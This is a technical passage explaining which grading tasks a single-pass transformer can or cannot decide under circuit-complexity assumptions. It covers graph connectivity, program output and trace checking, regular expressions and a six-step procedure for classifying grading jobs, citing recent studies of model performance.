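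Circular imports are another example. Some languages and build tools fail if a chain of module imports leads back to where it began. Deciding whether a one-way graph contains a cycle is complete for NL. But a student can prove that there are no circular imports by listing the modules so that each one imports only modules listed earlier, and the grader can check each import separately. To prove that there is a circular import, the student can show the cycle.

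The same question comes up in mathematics when someone retracts a lemma. If an edge leads from each result to every result its proof cites, Theorem 9 depends on Lemma 2 exactly when a route leads from Theorem 9 to Lemma 2. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov et al., 2024) uses a similar translation between graphs and logic. Statements such as "if Alice is a mammal, Alice is warm-blooded" are edges, and proving that Alice can shiver, given that she is a mammal, means finding a route from "mammal" to "can shiver".

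The translation works because each statement has only one condition. Suppose some theorems have two proofs, and we want to know which theorems can still be proved without Lemma 2. A theorem can still be proved if at least one of its proofs cites only results that can still be proved. Working this out requires reasoning with rules of the form "if X and Y, then Z", known as Horn clauses. Merrill and Sabharwal list this kind of reasoning among the problems complete for P. A grader might easily mistake the task for the simpler one of checking whether Theorem 9 cites Lemma 2 through a chain of other results.

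The length of the routes matters most in all these cases. A codebase may have 10,000 modules, but if no chain of imports has more than eight steps, three squarings are enough to determine whether any one module depends on another.

### What small transformers learn about connectivity

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trained two-layer transformers on random undirected graphs with 20 nodes. Given the adjacency matrix, the models had to predict for every pair of nodes at once whether a path joins them. A graph counted as correct only if every pair was correct. The models got almost all new random graphs right, but almost none of the graphs made of two separate ten-node chains or two separate ten-node groups in which every node is linked to every other.

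The models had learned to predict connectivity from the number of edges at each node. In a random graph, two nodes with many edges are usually connected. In the two groups of ten, every node has nine edges, but no path connects the groups.

Two layers would have been enough for the chains, since the longest distance in a chain of ten nodes is 9. Ye and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer and proved that L layers can handle distances of up to 3^L, and no more if the weights are never negative. Attention multiplies two copies of what the previous layers computed to get the scores, then applies the scores to a third copy, so each layer triples the distance, whereas squaring only doubles it. In experiments, two layers on 24-node graphs were over 99% accurate up to distance 9 and unreliable beyond it, and three layers on 64-node graphs behaved the same way at distance 27.

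The training data caused this failure. When two connected nodes are too far apart for the model to link them by following edges, counting edges often still gives the right answer, so training rewards counting. After Ye and colleagues removed the graphs with distances above 9 and retrained an ordinary two-layer transformer, it handled the two chains. Removing too much data also hurt, as one-layer models, which can cover distance 3, failed at that distance when trained only on distances up to 2.

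These models have vectors with more entries than the graph has nodes, so a single position can hold a complete row of the matrix. *Depth-Width tradeoffs in Algorithmic Reasoning of Graph Tasks with Transformers* (2025) finds that for dense graphs, a constant number of layers can decide connectivity if the width grows in proportion to the number of nodes, and that this much width is necessary. This can be consistent with Merrill and Sabharwal's proof that fixed-depth transformers stay within TC0 even with polynomial width, if the wide construction lets individual positions perform computations that constant-depth threshold circuits cannot. Unless TC0 = L, widening an ordinary fixed-depth transformer is not enough to let it decide connectivity.

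Saparov and colleagues trained models to name the next node on a route through a directed graph without cycles, given its edges, a start and a reachable goal. Random graphs made poor training data here too, because the goal was usually only a step or two away. A six-layer model trained on 883 million such examples did badly on longer searches. The same model was almost perfect on graphs of up to 41 nodes when its training examples covered all search distances equally and could not be solved by shortcuts that avoid the search.

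Tracing the computation inside these models showed something close to repeated squaring. Each node's vector recorded a set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer could double the size of these sets by merging them. The models didn't always merge the largest sets available, because they had more layers than they needed. That may be why a model trained on searches of up to 12 steps also succeeded on searches of 13 and 14 steps, but not on longer ones.

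For eight-layer models, the share of training runs that succeeded fell almost to zero as the graphs grew. On 31-node graphs, larger models showed no consistent advantage. Models still had trouble with larger graphs when they could write out their search step by step. All of these models were small, some with vectors of only 16 numbers, and Saparov and colleagues leave open whether much larger ones would do better. According to Ye and colleagues, Fu and others found in 2024 that frontier language models were almost perfect on small graphs.

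A transformer that writes out its search needs very few layers in principle. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) constructs a two-layer transformer that picks a valid move at every step of depth-first search, which moves to an unvisited neighbour if there is one and otherwise backs up. The transformer uses vectors whose length is proportional to the number of nodes. On dense graphs, a single layer would need capacity that grows with the square of the number of nodes. With k ≥ 3 layers, the transformer can also look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead before each move, which is 9 steps for six layers and 129 for ten.

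Ma and Sojoudi then fixed the first layer of the two-layer model and trained the second on relabelled copies of one simple 16-node graph. The model eventually chose valid moves in all 64,325 test situations, which came from 300 random graphs with cycles. It learned last to handle nodes with an edge back to the node the search had come from. This result is much better than the one Saparov and colleagues got with written search, but Ma and Sojoudi built most of the solution into the model before training began.

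Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, ask whether a model can learn to write out a search when training rewards only its final answer. The model receives a shuffled list of the edges in two separate chains, plus a starting node, and must name the last node of the chain containing that starting node. They prove that no fixed number of layers can do this in a single pass for chains of every length unless TC0 = NC1. The proof reduces the five cups problem to path ordering, and path ordering to this task. One layer is enough if the model writes down each node as it goes.

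Whether a model learns this method depends on how many training examples start near the end of a chain. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that with enough of these easy examples, a simplified one-layer model learns to follow the chain node by node, and can then do so from starting points much further back than any it trained on. Without them, the model hardly changes even after exponentially long training, because it almost never reaches the right answer in a way that would train it to follow the chain.

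## Checking what a program does when it runs

Suppose a student submits a five-line program and says that it prints 1. Running the program would check this, but a grader working in a single pass has only the program's text. The difficulty of checking whether a program outputs y on input x depends on what the program is allowed to do, and questions about every input are harder still.

| What the grader must judge | Difficulty | A single pass makes mistakes unless |
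|---|---|---|
| The output of swaps among five variables | NC1-complete | TC0 = NC1 |
| The output after repeating p = next[p] | L-complete | TC0 = L |
| The output of Boolean assignments that reuse earlier results | P-complete | TC0 = P |
| The output of any program within polynomially many steps | P-complete | TC0 = P |
| The output of any program within a step limit given in digits | EXPTIME-complete | (no exception) |
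| Whether two loop-free Boolean programs always agree | coNP-complete | TC0 = coNP |
| Whether a program ever stops | undecidable | (no exception) |

The programs below are too short to be hard themselves. Each stands for a family of similar programs of any length.

### One program and one input

The simplest family only swaps five variables:

```python
a, b, c, d, e = 1, 0, 0, 0, 0
a, b = b, a
b, e = e, b
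a, c = c, a
print(e)
```

The 1 moves from a to b and then to e, so the student is right. This is the five-cup problem with one line of code per swap, an encoding that Merrill and colleagues also use.

A list lets a program look up where to go next:

```python
next = [3, 0, 4, 1, 2]
p = 0
for i in range(5):
    p = next[p]
print(p)
```

Here p goes through 3, 1, 0, 3 and 1. Such a program can also express a pointer-following question. Its list stores the edges, with the target t and every dead end pointing to themselves, p starts at s, and the loop runs once for every node. The program prints t exactly when the edges lead from s to t.

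Raising the number of repetitions to 10^30 would not make this family harder. The list has five entries, so p must soon repeat a value, and here it cycles through 0, 3 and 1. Since 10^30 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, p would end at 3.

Straight-line Boolean code has no loops at all, but it can use a result more than once:

```python
a, b = True, False
c = a and not b
d = c or b
e = c and d
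print(d and not e)
```

It prints False. Both c and d feed two later expressions, so judging the output of such code is the circuit value problem.

General programs also have loops and memory that they can overwrite:

```python
m, i = [2, 2, 1], 0
while m[0] > 0:
    i = m[i]
    m[0] = m[0] - 1
print(i)
```

This one prints 1. Determining what such programs do within a polynomial number of steps is hard for P because straight-line Boolean code is a special case. It is also in P, because an ordinary computer can run the program for that many steps. This requires each step to change only a small amount of memory. Otherwise, starting from x = 2 and repeating x = x * x a hundred times would count as 100 steps but produce a number with about 2^100 binary digits.

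A step limit in ordinary digits allows far longer runs, because each extra digit multiplies the limit by ten:

```python
n, steps = 27, 0
while n != 1 and steps < 10**30:
    n = n // 2 if n % 2 == 0 else 3 * n + 1
    steps = steps + 1
print(n)
```

The loop halves n if n is even and replaces it with 3n + 1 if n is odd. It takes 111 rounds to reach 1, though nothing in the program's text suggests that number.

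For programs in general, judging the output within a step limit written in binary is complete for EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in at most 2^(n^k) steps for some fixed k. The reduction takes a program that solves one of these problems, fills in its input and sets the step limit to 2^(n^k). This limit has about n^k binary digits, so the resulting question has polynomial length.

This result does not depend on any unproved assumption. In 1965 Hartmanis and Stearns proved that computers can solve more problems when they have much more time, which implies that EXPTIME is larger than P. Everything a log-precision transformer computes in a single pass is in P, so no such transformer can judge all these programs correctly. The same is true if the programs may use only polynomially much memory, because judging them is then complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with that much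 memory. PSPACE is provably larger than L and therefore larger than uniform TC0.

### Claims about every input

Suppose the student has rewritten a function and claims that the new version does the same as the old one:

```python
def old(a, b, c):
    return (a and b) or (a and c)
def new(a, b, c):
    d = b or c
    return a and d
```

With three Boolean inputs, trying all eight cases confirms the claim that the two versions agree on every input. With 50 inputs, there are 2^50 cases. If the claim is false, one input on which the versions differ refutes it, and the grader only has to evaluate both versions on that input. The class coNP consists of problems whose "no" answers always have short, quickly checkable evidence.

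Deciding whether loop-free Boolean programs are equivalent is coNP-complete. The reduction is from deciding whether a formula is a tautology, that is, true for all values of its variables. One function returns the formula's value and the other returns True, so they are equivalent exactly when the formula is a tautology. Krebs, Limaye and colleagues (2013), in *Small Depth Proof Systems*, note that tautologies all have short, quickly checkable proofs if and only if NP = coNP, where NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have such proofs. So a student may have no short proof that a correct rewrite is correct. If a single pass could decide every such claim, then TC0 = coNP, and therefore P = NP.

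With loops, no algorithm at all can judge every claim. Suppose someone had written a function halts(code, data) that always returns the right answer to whether a program stops on the given data. One could then write this:

```python
def trouble(code):
    if halts(code, code):
        while True:
            pass
    return
```

When `trouble` runs on its own text, it loops forever if `halts` returns True and stops at once if `halts` returns False. The answer is wrong either way, so the function `halts` cannot exist.

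Deciding whether a program stops on every input is also impossible, since a program can have its data built in and ignore its input. Deciding whether two programs are equivalent is impossible too. If a program Q prints nothing, then Q stops exactly when a program that runs Q and then prints 1 is equivalent to one that just prints 1.

Models can still do well on the programs that people write. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,328 C programs from a software verification competition. About a third of the programs run forever on some input. GPT-5, with reasoning, had an F1 score of 0.98 for programs that always stop and 0.97 for the others. F1 combines how often a given verdict is right with the share of programs of that kind that the model finds, and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o, which does not reason before it answers, scored 0.73 and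 0.49.

When a model judged that a program could run forever, it also had to supply a graph of program states containing a cycle that the program could follow indefinitely. A standard tool can check such a graph in under a second, but GPT-5 supplied a valid one for only 41% of the programs it correctly judged could run forever. A grader that requires a valid graph would therefore reject many correct answers, while one that accepts a verdict alone has to work out for itself whether the program can run forever.

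### Checking a full trace

For a single run, the student can supply a trace, which is a record of the program's state after each step. In the definition used by *Automated Verification of Monotonic Data Structure Traversals in C* (2025), a trace is genuine if its first state is a permitted starting state and each later state follows from the one before in one step of the program. Here is the full trace of the program with the list m, after its first line has run:

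| Row | Next line | i | m[0] | m[1] | m[2] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

To check row 5, the grader needs only row 4 and the program. In row 4, line 3 comes next, i is 2, and m[2] is 1. So in row 5, i must be 1, the list must be unchanged, and line 4 must come next.

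This check doesn't depend on whether row 4 is correct, so a circuit can check all seven steps at the same time, just as it can check a written record of the red cup's positions. It also checks that row 0 is the right starting state and that row 7 is about to print the claimed value. No false trace can pass, because its first wrong row is either row 0, which fails the starting-state check, or a row directly after a correct one, which fails the check on that step.

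Looking up m[i] is also a shallow computation. For every address k, the circuit tests whether i = k and passes on the contents of m[k] only if they are equal. AC0 circuits can do this, and they can also copy, compare and add numbers. They can't multiply long numbers, so checking a program that multiplies them in one step requires threshold gates.

A full trace therefore turns a P-complete problem into one that a constant-depth circuit can solve. Krebs and colleagues point out that AC0 circuits can verify short proofs for every problem in NP. These circuits can even check parity, which they cannot compute on their own, if the proof includes, after each bit, whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.

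Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, used this kind of check on models' own work. They gave 15 models arithmetic procedures with 5 to 95 steps, such as "S5 = S4 / S2", and asked them to show every intermediate value. A step counted as correct if it followed from the values the model had already written, even if those values were wrong. From the shortest procedures to the longest, the average share of steps before the first error fell from 89% to 28%, and the share of correct final answers fell from 63% to 20%. Many outputs also contained fewer steps than the procedure, so a checker has to confirm that every step is present and correct.

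Full traces get long quickly. According to *An empirical study on the limitation of Transformers in program trace generation* (2025), their length is proportional to the product of the number of lines, the number of loop iterations and the size of the list. With 20 lines, 100 iterations and a list of 1,000 entries, a full trace has about two million values.

### What a shorter trace can leave out

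A trace can safely leave out values that haven't changed. Meta's Code World Model, a language model trained on Python traces, writes two dots in place of such values. To find a variable's current value, a checker looks for the latest earlier row that gives its value. It can test every earlier row at once, accepting a row if it contains a value for the variable and no row between it and the current one does. AC0 circuits can do this for all variables and all steps in parallel.

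If the table left out the memory altogether and contained only the "Next line" column, the grader could not read off m[0], which determines whether the loop should end after row 6. It would have to work out what line 4 has done to m[0] so far. In this program, counting how often line 4 has run is enough, but nothing so simple works in general. For straight-line Boolean code, the executed lines are always 1, 2, 3 and so on, so listing them gives the grader no information, and checking the output is still P-complete.

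As with the cups, checking stays easy when rows are skipped, as long as the gaps are short. Suppose each memory cell depends only on itself and its two neighbours one step earlier. After k steps, a cell depends on 2k + 1 cells, and a lookup table over their values has polynomial size if k is at most proportional to log n. But if gaps can be as long as √n steps, a single gap can contain the entire run of a smaller program, and the problem is P-complete again.

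Each step must also match the program. In *Debugging code world models*, Rahmani (2026) gave the Code World Model Python programs that repeatedly permute five variables, and the model wrote out each command followed by the full state. Its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 commands, but when Rahmani supplied the correct command at each step, the model was still 90% accurate after 128.

Most of the errors were therefore in copying the next command, not in applying it. In one example, the variables a, b and c held 6, 8 and 6, and the next command was a, b, c = b, a, c. The model instead wrote a, b, c = c, a, b and then the values 6, 6, 8, which are correct for the wrong command. A grader that checks each state only against the command written next to it would accept this trace.

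In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) tested how missing state information affects a transformer's training. They fine-tuned a small Qwen3 model on traces of 64 commands that rearrange five variables, with print statements that reveal part of the state. With a print after every command, the model could learn to track simple swaps, but its accuracy fell as the prints became sparser. When each command rearranged all five variables at once, the model never learned the task. A recurrent network called DeltaNet, with a suitable range of updates, learned this harder version and still worked on traces longer than those it was trained on.

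### How well models predict execution

The best-known test of whether models can predict a program's output is *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024), which uses 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. At the time, GPT-4 predicted 81% of the outputs correctly when it reasoned in writing first, and the open model Code Llama 34B got 46%.

The amount of text a model writes greatly affects its accuracy. On the same benchmark, *CWM* (2025) reports that the Code World Model scored about 67% when it answered directly, 88% when it wrote a full trace (497 tokens on average) and 94% when it reasoned in ordinary language (1,164 tokens on average). Many of the remaining errors in its traces are unrelated to the length of the computation. Rahmani found that 73% of the model's wrong answers on CRUXEval involved text strings, although strings made up only 46% of the outputs. This is partly because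 the model can miss a separator inside a larger token.

By 2026 the original benchmark was nearly solved. Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, measured 99.1% for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. When they tested the same functions on ten new inputs each, Gemini scored 99.4%, but GPT-5.2 fell to 79.6% and got every input right for only 56% of the functions. They used each company's default settings, so the difference could partly reflect how much the models reasoned before answering.

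When the new inputs made a function crash, GPT-5.2 predicted the right error only 15% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 81% after Spiess and colleagues added an instruction and an example about errors to the prompt. A low score on such a test can therefore result from a prompt that doesn't make clear what counts as an answer.

Average accuracy across 14 models fell as runs involved more decisions, such as loop tests and if-conditions. It was 59% for runs with at most one decision and 34% for runs with more than 27. Gemini 3 Pro was the exception, and its accuracy did not fall.

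*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (October 2026) varies the length of the run and the amount of reasoning. It uses 400 cases built from 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly from programming contests. Each program has one input that leads to a short run and one that leads to a longer run. In one case, a loop runs 5 times on the short input and 1,002 times on the long one. The models also had to give the values of several variables partway through a loop and just after it. They could not run code.

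| Model | Reasoning | Short run | Long run | Values inside loop | Values after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | high | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | minimal | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | high | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | off | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | high | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | off | 12.2% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

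Turning reasoning on made more difference than any change in the length of the run, but the longer input also caused errors. In 2,397 comparisons on identical Python code, it changed 528 answers from right to wrong and 147 from wrong to right.

The drop from 93% to 77% cannot be attributed to length alone, because a longer input can also send the program down different branches and produce larger numbers or longer outputs. Within a given type of question, doubling the run's length raised the odds of an error by only about 5%, which could be chance. Models can also sometimes find a formula for the result without following the loop.

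The hardest cases came from a single routine in NetworkX, a Python library for graphs. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning answered 6 of the 120 questions about that routine correctly, and the other six settings answered none correctly.

Models also struggled with loops in other recent tests. In *CodeSense* (2025), they found it easier to predict how many times a loop runs than the values of variables after it ends, perhaps because a line such as "for i in range(100)" states the number of iterations. *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (2025) reports that success at predicting loops fell from 41% on simpler real-world code to 20% on more complex code. In *CodeAlchemy* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted only 5.6% of traces exactly, but the researchers had selected the samples on which three other models did worst.

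None of these results tests the TC0 limit directly, and two experiments show that models without written reasoning can fail on tasks within that limit. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigns a number to each word, then asked them to add up the numbers for a list of words. Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not handle more than about six words with 80% accuracy. With reasoning, Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. Constant-depth threshold circuits can add any number of integers, so circuit depth cannot explain why the models failed without reasoning.

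The second experiment is closer to p = next[p]. Jin, Deng and Wang (2026), in *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It*, wrote programs such as K = apple, B = K, D = B, mixed in lines from other such chains, and asked what print(D) would output. Thirteen pretrained models, answering in a single pass, could reliably follow chains of only 1.4 to 3.6 lines. Joining links in pairs would cover a 24-line chain in five rounds, and the models had 16 to 64 layers.

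Jin and colleagues then trained a small adjustment to one layer of the 36-layer Qwen3-8B, leaving its original weights unchanged. The adjustment added 65,537 numbers, less than 0.01% of the model's size. Accuracy on 24-line chains rose from 15.5% to 99%, so the model already had most of the necessary mechanisms but wasn't using them. A version trained on longer programs was right 98% of the time on 40-line chains and 88% on 48-line chains. At 64 lines, a similarly trained version was right only 34% of the time in a single pass.

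## How to tell whether a grading job contains one of these problems

Permutations and graphs are seldom named in real grading jobs, so whoever sets up a grader has to recognise these problems in other forms. Recognising them matters most for models that always answer in a single pass. He and colleagues discuss one such model, Jev (2026), which returns a probability for each possible answer and is meant for jobs like classification and routing. A single pass is enough for many such jobs, and the following procedure helps find the exceptions.

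### Six steps

1. Write the job as a yes/no question and list everything the grader sees. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) used a language model to mark answers to trivia and medical questions. The model saw the question, a reference answer and the submitted answer, and replied YES or NO. Its job was therefore to decide whether two short texts agree. Without the reference answer, it would have had to decide whether the submitted answer is true, which is a different job. The list should also include any intermediate steps, test results or snapshots, because these can make a hard job easy.

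2. Name the quantity that grows. It might be the number of log entries, the depth of nesting, the number of modules or the length of a program's run. If nothing grows, a lookup table could hold every verdict and the theory doesn't apply. If two quantities can grow, classify the job once for each and once for both together.

3. Try to place the job inside TC0. One way is to state the criterion with a fixed number of phrases like "for every position", "for some position" and "for at least half of the positions", plus arithmetic on the positions. This is an informal version of FO(M), the logic that describes uniform TC0 exactly. "For every i, entry i is at most entry i + 1" is an example. The statement may also use sums, products, division, sorting and bracket matching, as long as the number of rounds stays fixed.

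4. If that fails, translate a known hard problem into the job. Updates whose order matters suggest permutations, nested conditions suggest formulas, links suggest graphs, and results that several later steps use suggest circuits. To keep the reduction shallow, make each part of the new instance depend on only a small part of the old one. The job may look nothing like the hard problem. *It Is NL-complete to Decide Whether a Hairpin Completion of Regular Languages* (2011) starts from graph reachability, turns it into a question about a finite-state machine, and turns that into a question about an operation on strings.

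5. Check that the translated instances resemble submissions the grader will meet. If they don't, find out what rules them out in practice (short inputs, shallow nesting, a limit on the number of variables) and classify the job again with that restriction.

6. State the verdict with its class and its assumption. For example: "This job is NL-complete as the number of modules grows, so no log-precision grader can do it correctly at every size in a single pass unless TC0 = NL."

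Sometimes steps 3 and 4 both fail, and the verdict is "unknown". In *LIKE Patterns and Complexity*, Petersen (2019) studied SQL's LIKE operator, in which % stands for any string. A binary string matches the pattern %1%1%1% exactly when it contains at least three ones. Such patterns can therefore express majority, which puts the matching problem outside AC0. Petersen also proved that logarithmic memory is enough to solve the problem, but left its exact complexity open. These two results give neither a TC0 circuit nor a proof of hardness for NC1.

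### A change log of swapped settings

An office has a network switch with five ports. At first, port 1 serves the office computers, port 2 the guests, port 3 the phones, port 4 the cameras and port 5 the printers. The change log reads:

- swap ports 2 and 4
- swap ports 1 and 2
- swap ports 4 and 5

A technician reports that the ports now serve the cameras, the office computers, the phones, the printers and the guests, in that order. The report is right for this short log.

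The grader receives the starting configuration, the log of swaps and the reported configuration. It must decide whether the swaps, applied in order, turn the starting configuration into the reported one. The log can get longer, but the number of ports stays at five.

Counting how often each port appears in the log can't settle the question. If the first two entries change places, the counts stay the same, but port 1 ends up with the guests instead of the cameras. Local comparison doesn't help either, because each entry lists two ports but not what they serve.

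The difficulty of the job depends heavily on the log's format. If the entries assigned values instead, as in "port 2 now serves the cameras", the last entry for each port would give its final value, and an AC0 circuit could find all five of those entries at once. The job would also be easy if each swap recorded what it moved, as in "swap port 2 (guests) and port 4 (cameras)", because a circuit could compare every entry in parallel with the latest earlier entry for the same port.

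The log in the example has neither feature, so the next step is to translate a hard problem into it. The obvious candidate is the word problem of A5, the group of even permutations of five objects. Any even permutation can be written as exactly four swaps, if necessary by adding pairs of identical swaps, which cancel out. Each permutation in the word problem's list becomes four log entries, and the technician's report becomes "the final configuration is the same as the starting one". That report is right exactly when the product of the permutations is the identity. A small lookup table can do the translation, so the job is NC1-hard. Like the word problem, it is also in NC1.

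The translated logs look like ordinary ones. They don't need a contrived order, because the scrambling argument for permutations shows that random lists are as hard as specially constructed ones. Their length is less realistic. A technician might swap ports a dozen times a year, but software that moves tasks between five machines could record thousands of swaps in a day.

Checking the final configuration is NC1-complete as the log grows. Unless TC0 = NC1, no log-precision grader can do it correctly at every length in a single pass. With four ports instead of five, the job would be in TC0. If the number of ports could grow as well, the job would still be in L, because a program can follow one setting at a time through the log.

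### A code review with a stated return value

A reviewer is looking at a function that computes the balance of a prepaid card. The balance can never fall below zero:

```python
def balance(entries):
    total = 0
    for amount in entries:
        total = max(0, total + amount)
    return total
```

A review comment states that the function returns 5 for the list [5, -8, 3, 4, -2]. The grader sees the function, the list and the comment, but no test output. In the first case, the function stays the same and only the list grows.

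The balance can be computed without stepping through the list, even though each total depends on the previous one and the order matters ([5, -8] gives 0, while [-8, 5] gives 5). It equals the largest sum of any stretch that runs to the end of the list, where the empty stretch counts as 0. For the list in the comment, these sums are 0, -2, 2, 5, -3 and 2, so the balance is 5.

The final balance is at least the sum of any stretch at the end of the list, because the total before the stretch is at least 0 and the rule against negative balances can only raise the total. It equals the sum of the stretch that begins just after the rule last raised the total to 0, or of the whole list if the rule never did. A threshold circuit can compute all n + 1 sums in parallel, then check that none exceeds 5 and at least one equals 5, so the job is in TC0 even though the code is a loop.

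If the grader must handle whatever function the reviewer is reading, the code is part of the input and can grow too. Straight-line Boolean code is then a special case, so the job is P-complete if runs have at most polynomially many steps.

Few people write thousands of Boolean assignments by hand, although a program that generates code might. Hard cases can also come from more ordinary functions:

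```python
def final_page(page, redirects):
    while page in redirects:
        page = redirects[page]
    return page
```

This function follows a website's redirects until it reaches a page that doesn't redirect. If the redirects never form a cycle, checking the stated result is a pointer-following problem, so it is L-complete as the table of redirects grows. Checking would again be easy if the table had only short chains of redirects.

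"Code review" is therefore too broad a description to have a complexity class, because the result depends on which functions the reviewer checks. Checking `balance` is in TC0. Checking `final_page` is beyond a single pass unless TC0 = L, and checking arbitrary functions is beyond a single pass unless TC0 = P.

Some researchers ask models to judge code without running it. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 score solutions to short Python problems, then checked the scores against the results of running the real tests. Sonnet, the stronger model, was the more reliable judge. With problems this short, the difference reflects how well the models read code and has little to do with the TC0 limit.

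### Regular expressions, proofs and essays

A regular expression is a pattern that describes a set of strings, such as all valid order numbers. A grader may check every submission against one fixed pattern or receive a new pattern with each submission.

For a fixed pattern, Göller and Manuel (2026), in *A Circuit Complexity Trichotomy For Regular Languages*, point out that earlier theorems leave only two possibilities. The job is either NC1-complete or in ACC0, a class of constant-depth circuits that can count modulo fixed numbers and that TC0 contains. Looking for the word "error" is on the easy side. *Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs* (2024) gives a hard example that is surprisingly short:

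```
([01]{3}(01*0|1))*
```

It matches strings made of blocks. Each block is any three bits followed by either a 1 or two 0s with nothing but 1s between them.

A program can check this pattern by tracking which of five states it is in, starting in state 1. Reading a 0 moves it from state 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 1. Reading a 1 moves it from 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4 and 4 to 1, and leaves it in state 5 if it is there. The string matches if the program ends in state 1.

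These two moves are enough to play the cup game. The string 0000000010 swaps states 1 and 2 and returns the other three to where they began. Similar strings swap any other pair. A list of cup swaps can therefore be written as a string of zeros and ones. If the red cup starts in position 1, this string matches exactly when the cup ends in position 1.

Matching gets harder if the pattern is part of the input. Petersen lists the problem as NL-complete for classical regular expressions and NP-complete for those with back references, which require part of the text to repeat an earlier part. *Hardness of Regular Expression Matching with Extensions* (Nogami, Nakamura and Terauchi, 2026) places other extensions in between. The problem is LOGCFL-complete if patterns can require a text to match two expressions at once, and P-complete if they can also require a text not to match an expression. LOGCFL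 lies between NL and P and consists of the problems reducible to parsing context-free languages.

Program testing involves a similar distinction between one instance and all of them. *AlgoVeri* (2026) contrasts passing a finite set of unit tests with being correct on every possible input. A grader that is given the test results only has to check that none failed. If it is given only the code and the tests, it has to work out the result of each run. Even correct predictions for every test don't establish that two functions always agree.

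Formal proofs, like full traces, are easier to check than their length suggests because each step can be checked locally. *Verifying Proofs in Constant Depth* (Beyersdorff, Datta and colleagues, 2012) applies the same local check to written-out computations in general. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) shows that checking a chain of deductions is in TC0 when each link must appear in a known set of links. The same approach works for a formal proof if every line names a simple rule and the lines it uses. But in proof assistants such as Lean, a single line can require the checker to carry out a long computation, which may make the job much harder.

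*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes tasks with a checkable answer from those on which people's judgments differ. Grading an essay's tone is a task of the second kind. If two careful readers disagree about whether an essay is too informal, there is no single function for a circuit to compute. One could define the right answer as the majority vote of a particular panel, but nobody knows of a reduction from a hard problem to such a vote, though that doesn't show that the job is easy.

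The table brings these jobs together. Unless a row says otherwise, the grader sees only the submission and the claim about it.

| Job | Class | Reason | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a ledger add up to the stated total? | TC0 | A circuit can add all the entries in blocks | He and colleagues |
| Is the result of a long multiplication right? | TC0 | The product is a sum of shifted copies of one number | He and colleagues |
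| Is a list in order? | AC0 | Each entry needs comparing only with the next | Direct argument |
| Does a text match a fixed regular expression? | In TC0 or NC1-complete | It depends on whether the pattern's state changes contain a non-solvable group | Göller and Manuel |
| Does a text match a regular expression supplied with it? | NL-complete, or harder with extensions | The expression can encode a graph, and a match is a route through it | Petersen; Nogami and colleagues |
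| Is this the final chess position, given each move's start and target squares? | NC1-complete | Moves can rearrange five pieces in any way | Merrill and colleagues |
| Do any modules depend on each other in a cycle? | NL-complete | In a graph without cycles, adding an edge from t to s creates one exactly when s reaches t | Reduction from reachability |
| Does a nested policy allow this request? | NC1-complete; TC0 if the nesting depth is fixed | The policy is a Boolean formula | Buss |
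| Will this code pass its unit tests within polynomially many steps? | P-complete | The code can be any Boolean circuit | Ladner |
| Did it pass, given the result of every test? | AC0 | No result may be a failure | Direct argument |
| Do two functions agree on every input? | coNP-complete for loop-free Boolean code; undecidable in general | Comparing a formula with the constant True tests whether it is a tautology | Reductions from tautology and halting |
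| Do two regular expressions match the same strings? | PSPACE-complete; undecidable with back references | A pattern can describe the errors in a record of a computation | Petersen |
| Is a formal proof valid, given a simple rule for every line? | TC0 | A circuit can check all the lines at once | Beyersdorff and colleagues; *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* |
| Is an essay relevant, and is its tone right? | No known class | The right answer has no agreed formal definition | *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* |

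The limits in the PSPACE-complete and undecidable rows do not depend on any unproved assumption. For the other problems believed to lie beyond TC0, a single pass could still succeed if TC0 turned out to equal the class listed in the table.

### Common mistakes

A valid proof that a grading job is hard starts from an arbitrary instance of a known hard problem and translates it into an instance of the job. The easiest mistake is to translate in the other direction. For example, someone might argue that checking whether a list is in order must be hard, because a program can do it and predicting what programs do is P-complete. The same argument would imply that a single pass can't tell whether a text begins with the letter A. It fails because it turns the easy job into an instance of the hard problem, which shows only that the hard problem is at least as hard as the job.

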